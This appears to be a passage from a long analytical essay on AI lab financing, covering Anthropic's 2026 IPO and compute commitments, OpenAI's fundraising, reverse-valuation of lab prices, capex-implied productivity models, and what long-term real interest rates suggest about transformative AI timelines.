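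Some of the money may also never arrive. OpenAI's $122bn was a set of commitments, and Anthropic's $65bn included $15bn that hyperscalers had already promised. A post-money valuation counts committed money as if the lab had already received it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts behind such promises. Google can tie $30bn of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. A lab that missed its revenue targets could therefore lose funding when it needed it most.

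Investors who also supply an AI lab have a further reason to pay a high price for its shares. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10bn, while Anthropic committed to spend $30bn on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Microsoft kept 20% of that $30bn as profit, it would earn $6bn, more than the most it promised to invest. However, financial investors such as ICONIQ (Series F) and GIC and Coatue (Series G) led Anthropic's rounds. Lead investors normally negotiate the price, so the suppliers probably increased the size of the rounds more than the valuations.

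### How much OpenAI still needs

By early October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to raise another $30bn at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4tn, according to Bloomberg reports that Peterson cites. In June it had also filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, which lets it list later but doesn't oblige it to (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

OpenAI will need much more than $30bn. Peterson also cites a *Financial Times* report of a private presentation that projected a free-cash-flow deficit of $278bn from 2026 to 2030. That averages $56bn a year, so the new round would cover about six months. Even if all of the $122bn arrived and went towards the deficit along with the new $30bn, OpenAI would still need another $126bn. It could shrink the deficit by building less, since much of the money would presumably go on compute.

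### Anthropic goes public

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Banks known as underwriters then collect orders within a price range, the company and the banks set a final price, and the shares start trading on an exchange.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and published its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million shares at $83 each.

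*Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that orders had reached nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. As with bonds, that figure probably exaggerates demand. The higher price and the larger number of shares are better evidence, because investors had to pay that price for those shares.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.49tn, counting shares it may still have to issue to employees and others. That was 54% more than in May, but less than the $2tn investors had expected over the summer. Technology shares had since fallen, with the Nasdaq 100 index down 13% from its peak in early October.

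News reports gave very different totals for the money raised. Most of them were correct but counted different shares:

| What the total includes | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| The offering as first planned | 825m | $68.5bn |
| The final offering | 980m | $81.3bn |
| Only the shares in it that Anthropic sold | 956m | $79.4bn |
| The final offering plus the underwriters' extra shares | 1,127m | $93.5bn |
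| All of that plus a private sale to seven partners | 1,440m | $119.5bn |

The underwriters fully exercised their option to buy 15% more shares. After the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported receiving $91.6bn from the public offering and $26.0bn from the private sale, or $117.6bn before fees. About $2bn more went to existing shareholders, whom Dina identifies as the seven co-founders. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) gives the commonly quoted $81bn as the amount raised for Anthropic, but that figure includes the co-founders' money and leaves out much of what the company received. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, counts $126.8bn in all of Anthropic's earlier funding, so the two sales nearly doubled the total.

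### Who bought, and how the shares have traded

The seven partners were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, all of which make AI hardware or rent it out. They supplied 22% of the $119.5bn, and some of that money will probably return to them as sales. Up to 20% of the shares in the public offering were available to individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Some professional investors did not buy. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

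Buyers got a share of future profits but little control, because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a separate trust can choose most of the board.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2tn (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They fell to around $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). Had Anthropic sold its IPO shares at the closing price, it would have raised almost $16bn more.

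A week later the shares fell below $83, to as low as $73.85, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that they reached $123.18 on 3 December. Based on the share count used for the $1.49tn figure, Anthropic's valuation rose from about $1.3tn to $2.2tn in under two weeks. Its long-run prospects are unlikely to have improved by two-thirds in that time, so any single day's valuation is only a rough guide to what investors expect.

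### Revenue and losses

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0bn in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6bn in the second quarter and $1.4bn a year earlier. The company went from an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567m in the third.

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on a $2.0bn non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0bn of compute that it rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. If long-term contracts had supplied the same capacity for 12% less, Anthropic would have had no operating loss. The loss is therefore partly a result of customer demand exceeding what Anthropic had planned for.

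The net loss was far larger, at $104bn for the first nine months of the year on revenue of $33.2bn. Most of it came from how Anthropic accounted for its convertible notes, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10bn this way and its share price then triples. It now owes the lender shares worth $30bn, and may record the extra $20bn as a loss even though no cash has left the company. Existing shareholders bear the cost because the exchange leaves them owning a smaller part of the company. A large part of the $104bn therefore reflects how quickly Anthropic's valuation rose, and the operating loss is a better guide to whether the business covers its expenses.

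The contracts also show that Broadcom's $42bn of financing is entirely circular, with no cash coming from Broadcom. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly rent for chips, and Broadcom accepts notes in place of the rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $10bn of deferred rent would grow to about $12bn of debt after two years.

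### $895bn of commitments

In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4bn, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9bn, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay $70.7bn in the year to September 2027 and a further $381bn from then to the end of 2030, an average of $117bn a year. About half of the total falls due after 2030.

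At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic earns about $68bn a year. Even if it paid no staff, that would not quite cover the first year's payments and would fall far short of the later ones. The money from the listing would cover about one of those later years' payments. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, though much more slowly than it has so far.

Anthropic can't cancel most of these commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8bn that is conditional or that one side can end, which leaves about $680bn that is firmer. Some of the conditional contracts would lapse only if a supplier failed to get its financing, buildings or permits, so Anthropic can't choose to cancel them. Only $4.3bn of the $213.8bn falls due by September 2027.

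Anthropic's firm commitments include at least $121.3bn to Google, $110.0bn to Amazon and $44.9bn to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the cloud capacity, but pays only as the capacity arrives, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic itself has committed to for compute. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026, signed customer contracts covered only about $10.8bn of future revenue.

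Anthropic takes this risk because it has to reserve compute well in advance, typically 12 to 18 months according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Early commitments have paid off so far. Compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). But because these bills are fixed, they would become a heavy burden if revenue fell.

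### SpaceX as a rival and a landlord

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI lab xAI. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77tn, higher than Anthropic's, and raised $75bn, or $86.2bn including the extra shares its underwriters sold. It is harder to tell from its share price what investors think of AI, because they are also buying a stake in its rocket and satellite businesses.

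SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. According to inter.capital, SpaceX's May filing showed a contract worth $1.25bn a month until May 2029. The companies now have two agreements, which Cape Fear Advisors expects to cost about $3.1bn a month, or $37bn a year, at full delivery. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company in October, driven by its AI business. Money that investors put into Anthropic can therefore help pay for a competing lab.

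These contracts are among Anthropic's most flexible, since either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could save money quickly if demand fell, but SpaceX could also take the capacity back while Anthropic was still waiting for its own long-term supply.

When Anthropic first filed, some analysts doubted there was enough investor demand for two big AI listings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. SpaceX and Anthropic have since raised about $204bn together in under six months. OpenAI could be the third American company to list above $1tn in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that no company had previously listed above that value on a US exchange.

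### How Chinese labs raise money

Many of China's best-known AI models come from large internet companies that pay for them out of other income. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, earns money from its shopping and cloud businesses, ByteDance from advertising and Tencent from games. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380bn yuan (about $53bn) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek began with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also runs. Labs inside a larger company, including Google DeepMind, have no share price of their own.

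Two independent labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic listed in New York. Oreskovic calls Anthropic the first company devoted purely to frontier models to go public, which is true only if neither Zhipu nor MiniMax counts as a frontier lab. Zhipu raised about $560m and MiniMax about $620m, while Anthropic raised roughly a hundred times their combined total.

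Chinese AI labs also raise money from the state. Funds backed by cities such as Hangzhou and Chengdu invested in Zhipu before it listed, and in early 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60bn yuan ($8bn). A city may accept a poor return if it gains jobs or a local technology industry, so the prices state funds pay are weaker evidence of expected profits than those private investors pay. State funds may also be slower to pull out when private investors lose confidence.

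### What a listing changes

A private lab has to negotiate each funding round with a few investors who can put in very large sums. Once listed, it can sell more shares to anyone, sometimes within days, and can also use its shares to buy other companies.

Listing also legally requires a company to publish financial data, as Manx Radio explained when Anthropic announced its plans. Before the prospectus came out, outsiders had to rely on run rates that Anthropic chose to announce, and PitchBook had to estimate its profit margin from data about compute. The accounts now show that the announced run rates were close to actual revenue. Anthropic claimed over $5bn a year in August 2025, and its revenue for that quarter works out at $5.5bn a year. It claimed over $47bn in May 2026, and the accounts imply about $46bn. As a listed company, Anthropic has to report every quarter. Outsiders can't check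 OpenAI's revenue in the same way until it publishes its own accounts.

A listed lab's share price affects how much it can raise. At $123.18 a share, Anthropic could raise $50bn by issuing about 406 million shares. At $73.85, it would need to issue 677 million. Employees, lenders and customers can see such a fall as it happens. A private lab has no public share price, so if it has enough cash, it can wait for a better market before anyone values it again.

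## What valuations and spending imply about expected returns

Investors normally forecast a company's profits to estimate what its shares are worth, but reverse valuation starts from the price investors have paid and works out the revenue that would justify it. Economists can treat capital spending the same way, by working out how productive data centres must become to repay their cost. Both methods show what investors and managers would have to believe for their decisions to make sense, but not whether those beliefs are right.

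### From a price to a revenue figure

Suppose a company will make $10bn in profit a year forever and investors want a 10% return. They would pay $100bn for it, because 10% of $100bn is $10bn. Someone who knew only the price and the required return could work backwards to the $10bn. If investors wanted 5%, the same price would imply a profit of $5bn a year.

Peterson applies this reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic with an equation that allows for fast growth and early losses:

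> λP = the sum, over years t = 1 to T, of R₀ × (R_T / R₀)^(t/T) × m_t / (1 + r)^t
>
> plus q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]

| Symbol | Meaning | Reference case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Valuation at the latest funding round | OpenAI $852bn, Anthropic $965bn | same |
| λ | Fraction of that valuation the business itself must justify | 1 | 1 |
| R₀ | Yearly revenue at the start | OpenAI $24bn, Anthropic $47bn | same |
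| R_T | Yearly revenue in the final year, the unknown | solved for | solved for |
| T | Number of years | 10 | 10 |
| m_t | Free cash flow per dollar of revenue in year t (the cash margin) | rises from −10% to 25% | rises from −10% to 40% |
| r | Discount rate, the yearly return investors require | 15% | 10% |
| g | Yearly growth after year T | 2% | 2% |
| q | Fraction of the value after year T that counts | 1 | 1 |

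The first line adds up the company's free cash flow over ten years, with revenue growing by the same percentage every year. Dividing by (1 + r)^t converts each year's cash into today's money. If r is 15%, $115 due in a year is worth $100 now. The second line is the terminal value, which covers every year after the tenth.

In the reference case OpenAI needs revenue of $1.32tn in year ten and Anthropic $1.47tn, which means growing by 49% and 41% a year. In the easier case they need $347bn and $386bn, or growth of 31% and 23%. Peterson also changes the assumptions one at a time:

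| Change from the reference case | OpenAI, year ten | Anthropic, year ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,321bn | $1,469bn |
| Margin reaches 40% | $797bn | $879bn |
| Discount rate is 10% | $571bn | $638bn |
| Both of these (the easier case) | $347bn | $386bn |
| Five years of losses, then a break-even year | $1,440bn | $1,634bn |
| Only half the terminal value counts | $2,168bn | $2,389bn |

### Why the discount rate matters so much

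About three-quarters of each company's value in the reference case comes from cash it would earn after year ten. A lower discount rate raises the value of that cash in two ways. A dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents today at 10% and 25 cents at 15%. The cash flows after year ten, valued as of that year, are worth 12.8 times the year-ten cash flow at 10% and 7.8 times at 15%. Each dollar of year-ten cash flow therefore adds $4.92 of terminal value to today's price at 10%, compared with $1.94 at 15%.

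Starting revenue matters far less. Doubling it lowers the year-ten requirement by only 2–3%, because the extra sales come in years when the company makes little or no cash.

Nobody can observe the discount rate directly. Wachter and Wachter use 15% for AI investment, from a published range of 10–25%, and about 8% for the American stock market. Anthropic's May valuation is therefore consistent with either investors who want a 15% return and expect $1.47tn of revenue, or investors who want 10% and expect $638bn.

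### Anthropic at its listing price

Peterson's calculations predate Anthropic's listing. The following results are new calculations, not Peterson's, that apply the same equation to a valuation of $1.5tn and starting revenue of $68bn, which is four times the third quarter's $17bn.

Under the reference assumptions, Anthropic would need about $2.29tn of revenue in year ten, which means growing 42% a year. Its free cash flow that year would be about $570bn, compared with the roughly $170bn a year that Alphabet's operations currently generate before capex. Under the easier assumptions, Anthropic would need about $600bn of revenue in year ten, or growth of 24% a year.

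Anthropic is ahead of this path for now. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in the past year, and growth of 42% a year would bring it to $137bn in two years. Peterson cites a Reuters report that the company forecasts $190–200bn for 2028. If it meets that forecast, its revenue will still need to grow by about 36% a year for the following eight years, from a base larger than the current revenue of Amazon's cloud division.

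The revenue Anthropic would need also depends on its share price. EconoTimes reports that the shares closed at $119.68 on 3 December, which implies a valuation of about $2.15tn. Under the reference assumptions, Anthropic would then need $3.3tn of revenue in year ten (2036), about $1tn more than at the share price two weeks earlier.

OpenAI, by contrast, has cut the valuation it is seeking to $1.25tn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). It does not plan to list until 2027, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Interpolating between Peterson's results puts OpenAI's requirement at about $1.96tn in the reference case and $520bn in the easier case.

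Subscriptions would cover only a small part of this. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI $52.8bn a year. Even at its lower March valuation, OpenAI would need another $295bn in the easier case, or $1.27tn in the reference case, from software developers and companies that pay by usage. Consulting and installation work would not cover the rest either. Accenture, one of the largest firms in that business, generates about 3% of the cash flow that either lab would need in the reference case.

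### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter reason backwards from capex instead of share prices. They assume the five hyperscalers expect to earn back what they spend, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for that to happen.

They first estimate how much AI equipment the companies owned before the boom. Capex in 2022 was $155bn. If that spending only replaced equipment the companies lost, and a quarter of their equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, they owned 155/0.25 = $620bn of it. Capex from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452bn, including the June forecast for 2026 and the authors' estimate for 2027.

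In the model, each extra dollar a company spends on equipment earns less than the one before, so the company keeps buying until the last dollar earns only the return that investors require. If productivity doubles, the company can double its equipment before returns fall back to that level. More generally, the amount of equipment it owns grows in proportion to productivity.

To keep the sum simple, Wachter and Wachter put all of the expansion in the first year. Measured in multiples of the original $620bn, that year costs x − 1 for new equipment plus 0.25 for replacements. Each of the next three years costs 0.25x for replacements. The four years add up to 1.75x − 0.75, which must equal actual spending of 2452/620. Solving for x gives:

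> x = (2452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The companies would increase their equipment from $620bn to about $1,670bn. This would cost about $1,200bn in the first year and $417bn in each of the next three.

The planned spending therefore makes sense if AI-sector productivity rises to about 2.7 times its level before the boom. That figure applies only to the AI sector, which made up about 3% of the model's economy before the boom. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter says the companies' earnings need to rise by roughly the same multiple, and that this should happen by 2030.

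The result depends on when the spending happens and how long the equipment lasts. Spending rose every year instead of jumping at the start, so by 2027 the companies will have replaced less equipment than the formula assumes and spent more of the money on expansion. The paper's slides give 3.4 to 5.0 if the expansion comes at the end. Longer-lasting equipment lowers the result. If only 15% wears out each year, a rate the paper also considers, the same formula gives 2.2.

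### Three scenarios and two coin flips

Wachter and Wachter then ask what happens if AI makes further jumps of the same size. They give a new jump a 50% chance in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. The GDP gains come on top of ordinary growth.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Gain in GDP | AI share of the economy | Later AI capex per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $441bn |
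| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $1,186bn |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $3,192bn |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending. The other two depend on the coin flips, and the 50% probability assumes maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event because there were no data from which to estimate it.

Weighting the three GDP gains by their probabilities gives an average of 26%. The Capitol Forum's interviewer suggested that 30% might be a more realistic chance of another jump, which would lower the average to 16%. A 10% chance would lower it to less than 9%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* advises readers to use the moderate scenario and treat the others as unlikely extremes. This advice is sensible, but it departs from the model, which gives the two higher scenarios a combined probability of 75%.

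The moderate scenario would also hurt chip sellers and data-centre lenders. Annual capex would settle at $441bn, about 60% below the estimate for 2027, because companies would have finished expanding and would only be replacing old equipment. Spending could therefore fall that far even if every data centre built so far earned its expected return.

The model bases the chance of further jumps after 2030 on stock market data. American shares pay dividends worth about 1.1% of their price. If investors want 8% a year, the other 7% or so has to come from dividend growth. An annual chance of about 4% of a 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth in the AI sector. This step is weak because companies also return cash by buying back shares, so the dividend yield understates what investors receive and overstates the growth they need. The calculation also assigns the whole market's expected growth rate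 to the AI sector.

### Why the paper gives both 58 and 40

The paper's abstract gives the singularity scenario's gain as 58 percentage points of GDP by 2030, while its introduction gives about 40. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but readers can work out the reason from its equations.

Each year, companies in the model close a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want. If the second extra jump arrives in 2030, they have the better technology but only about a third of the data-centre capacity to go with it. With that capacity, the model gives a GDP gain of 39–40% in 2030. The gain passes 50% around 2032 and approaches 58% as the companies finish building.

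The model's figure for 2030 is 40. The abstract gives 58 for that year, but 58 is where the economy ends up if no more jumps follow.

### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates productivity gains from the tasks people do rather than from what companies spend. He uses Hulten's theorem, by which the economy-wide productivity gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. Writing in Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save about 14% on each. Multiplying these gives 0.64%, close to his published ceiling of 0.66% over the decade. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an early draft gave 0.71%, which is probably why people often cite 0.7%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that by June 2026 Acemoglu expected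 about 0.55%.

Wachter and Wachter say that even their moderate scenario is "an order of magnitude" above such estimates, but they are comparing their 5.4% for GDP with Acemoglu's figure for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and equipment combined. Unlike GDP, that measure leaves out growth that comes from installing more equipment. Lichtenberg gives Acemoglu's GDP estimate as 1–1.5%, so the moderate scenario is about four or five times as high. More than a fifth of the 5.4% would also go on replacing worn-out AI equipment, which GDP counts as output although it leaves nobody better off.

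Most of the remaining gap comes from how useful each side thinks AI is. Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings from AI on experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. With that data, his method gives a gain of about 0.06 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) does the same kind of calculation with data from conversations with Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. Tasks in those conversations went 9 to 12 times as fast, which raised the estimated gain to 0.7–1.2 percentage points a year.

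The newer estimate is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that a model's ability to complete a task doesn't make it cost-effective to use. But according to the same note, the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling every several months, so savings measured in 2023 are a poor guide to the next decade. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, already sees signs of AI gains in American national data that statisticians revised upwards in early 2026. Acemoglu's 0.66% now looks too low, and his formula leaves out new products and discoveries because it counts only savings on existing tasks.

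### What the spending estimate takes for granted

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest rationally, as Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum. The 2.7-times gain is what the spending would need to pay off, so it isn't evidence that the spending will pay off. If managers are too optimistic, or are overspending to beat their rivals, the true gain is smaller. The companies' plans also imply very different gains. If each company expected to be the only survivor, Amazon's spending would require a gain of 2.0 times and Oracle's a gain of 6.1 times.

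The model also assumes that the last dollar of investment earns exactly the return investors require. A company with little competition would stop building earlier to keep its prices high. The same capex would then imply a gain of more than 2.7.

The required return doesn't affect the result only if it stayed the same throughout the boom. If enthusiasm for AI had cut it from 15% to 10%, companies would have wanted about 22% more equipment even with no improvement in the technology, and the productivity gain implied by their spending would be 2.2 instead of 2.7. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has risen, if anything, which would raise the estimate.

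A more serious problem is that companies build for the future as well as the present. The formula treats all capex through 2027 as a response to a jump that has already happened. If managers already saw a 50% chance of another jump within a year, they would build extra capacity for it. Solving the model again with that assumption gives a jump of only about 1.9 times, and a moderate GDP gain nearer 3% than 5%. The same capex could mean that AI is already very productive, or that it is moderately productive and managers are betting on more.

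Finally, in the model, companies can raise any amount of money at the same required return. In practice, lenders limit how much they hold of any one borrower's debt and charge some borrowers much more. Late deliveries and power shortages also hold back construction. Companies that can't build as much as they want probably expect larger gains than their capex implies. Financing has constrained neoclouds more than the five hyperscalers in the data, so construction delays probably affect this estimate more than financing limits do.

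The required gain ranges from about 1.9 to 5 times, depending on which of these assumptions changes. Even a 1.9-fold gain would be large for a few years, so the companies' spending is strong evidence that their managers expect AI to become much more valuable, though much weaker evidence of how valuable it will be.

### Very profitable is not the same as transformative

Investors can be right about AI's profits without transformative AI being near. Transformative AI would greatly and lastingly change economic growth or the risk of human extinction. In the moderate scenario, AI would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth until 2030, and growth would then slow again unless another jump arrived. This falls well short of transformative AI, but the companies would still earn their required return on everything they plan to build through 2027.

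The model can't show when transformative AI will arrive either. Wachter and Wachter placed the coin flips in 2028–2030 partly because industry leaders and forecasters expect large advances around then, so using the result to support those forecasts would be circular.

Anthropic's valuation is just as hard to turn into a date for transformative AI. Peterson's equation assumes that a lab will still be selling its products in a fairly ordinary economy decades from now, since most of the lab's value comes from after year ten. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years might also expect enormous profits, a government takeover, or a disaster that makes shares worthless. A share price averages these possibilities. Investors might pay $1.5tn for Anthropic because they are confident it is worth that much, or because they see a one-in-ten chance that it will be worth $15tn and otherwise expect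 nothing.

Comparing the two methods gives a rough idea of how optimistic the labs' investors are. At Anthropic's listing price and the $1.25tn valuation that OpenAI is seeking, the two labs would need about $4.25tn of combined revenue in 2036 under the reference assumptions. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the whole AI sector would produce about $2.0tn a year shortly after 2030 in the moderate scenario. Even after adjusting that figure for inflation and the model's projected growth to 2036, the two labs would need slightly more than the entire sector's output. Under the easier assumptions they would need only $1.1tn, which could fit within the sector's output. So either the labs' shareholders accept a fairly low return and expect high margins, or they are counting on AI to go further than it does in the moderate scenario.

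### Who captures the gains

AI could also change the economy without making its developers rich. Wachter and Wachter's model assumes that AI companies capture the productivity gains. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum, "they grab the profits and we all just pay them money". The model leaves out the benefits to other businesses that use AI to cut their costs, so it may understate AI's effect on GDP. Jessica Wachter also said the paper doesn't address who would ultimately benefit.

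Peterson asks what share of customers' spending the labs would need. If people and businesses spent $5tn on AI software and services in 2036, a figure used only for illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of it in the reference case at their spring valuations. They would need about 85% with Anthropic at its listing price and OpenAI at $1.25tn. In the easier case, the shares would be 15% and 22%. An 85% share would leave only about 15% for Google, Chinese labs and all the businesses that build products on AI models.

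Other companies already take part of the money that AI developers' models generate. Cloud marketplaces handled 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and kept about 16% of those sales as fees. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Ginkgo sells a product based on that result, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. The robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models and developed its own.

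Competition also lets customers keep more of the gain. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform, on the amount of text its customers process with AI models. OpenAI's volume there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that volume at published prices rose by only about 15%. One month on one platform is weak evidence, and customers may simply have moved to cheaper models. If the pattern lasted, people could use far more AI every year while the labs' revenue fell well short of the level needed to justify their share prices.

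## What long-term interest rates say about AI timelines

The interest rate on safe government debt may be a better guide than an AI lab's share price to when investors expect AI to change the whole economy, because it doesn't depend on which company wins customers or how much that company can charge them. Since 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that long-term rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. Other economists have since found several ways AI could leave rates unchanged or lower them.

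The argument concerns real interest rates, or rates minus expected inflation. Some governments sell inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. A lender who buys one yielding 2% gains 2% a year in purchasing power regardless of inflation, so these yields measure real rates fairly directly.

### Why people who expect riches or extinction save less

In their original 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from the idea that people save, and so spend less now, in order to spend more later. Saving has little benefit for people who expect to be much richer later anyway, because an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. It has even less benefit for people who expect to be dead. If many people came to expect either outcome, they would save less and try to borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining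 savings.

Transformative AI could bring about either one. The authors define aligned transformative AI as technology that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. The formula below is a standard one in economics. The authors include extinction risk in the impatience term, but it is easier to follow as a separate term:

> r = ρ + δ + g/σ

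Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later), δ is the annual risk of extinction and g is expected growth in consumption. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to shift their spending over time. If σ is high, a small rise in interest is enough to persuade them to wait. With the authors' baseline values of 1% for ρ and 1 for σ, the formula gives these rates:

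| What people expect | Calculation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3% |
| 30% growth | 1 + 0 + 30 | 31% |
| 2% growth and a 5% annual risk of extinction | 1 + 5 + 2 | 8% |

The 31% can be checked by hand. When σ is 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already spends. Someone who will spend 30% more next year values a dollar received then at 1/1.3, or 77 cents today. Adjusting for impatience lowers this to 76 cents. That person will lend a dollar only if they get back at least 1/0.76, or about $1.31, next year.

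Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, growth of 30% implies a real interest rate of 16%, and the real rates in the paper's data never went above 5%.

Share prices are a worse guide to timelines than long-term interest rates, because they reflect both hopes of profit and fears of extinction or a government takeover. According to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), even the prospect of faster growth has an unclear effect on share prices, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. When σ is 1, the two effects cancel out.

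### Evidence from many countries

Earlier researchers usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which made their measures of real rates unreliable. Chow and colleagues used inflation-protected bonds where they existed. For a larger sample of up to 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' inflation expectations from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default.

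When forecasters raised a country's expected growth by one percentage point, its real interest rate tended to rise by about half a point (estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53). If that average held far outside the range of the data, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 points, which is less than the 28 in the table above but still easy to notice.

For ordinary changes in growth, however, the link is very loose. Changes in growth forecasts explained only 1–10% of the changes in real rates. The 2023 paper also did not include a finished test of whether growth expectations cause higher rates or merely accompany them. By December 2024, the paper had been renamed *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract stated that growth expectations do cause higher rates. A 2026 version makes the same central argument.

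Nobody can test the effect of extinction risk directly, so the evidence comes from people who learn that they will live longer or die sooner than they thought. Families in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But investors have no information about AI that is as clear and personal as a medical test result.

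The argument also applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. People who expect to live through a disaster have a reason to save for it, and that saving lowers interest rates. Fear of a severe but survivable AI disaster could therefore lower rates.

### Two readings of low rates

In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a real yield of −2.4%. The American 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations for these low yields: either investors were well informed and transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly mistaken and anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise. They estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1tn of profit available in the US Treasury market alone.

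They found the first explanation reasonable, because financial markets are often good at combining what many people know. They thought yields were strongest as evidence against timelines of ten years or less. They also called their argument only one of several models a forecaster should use.

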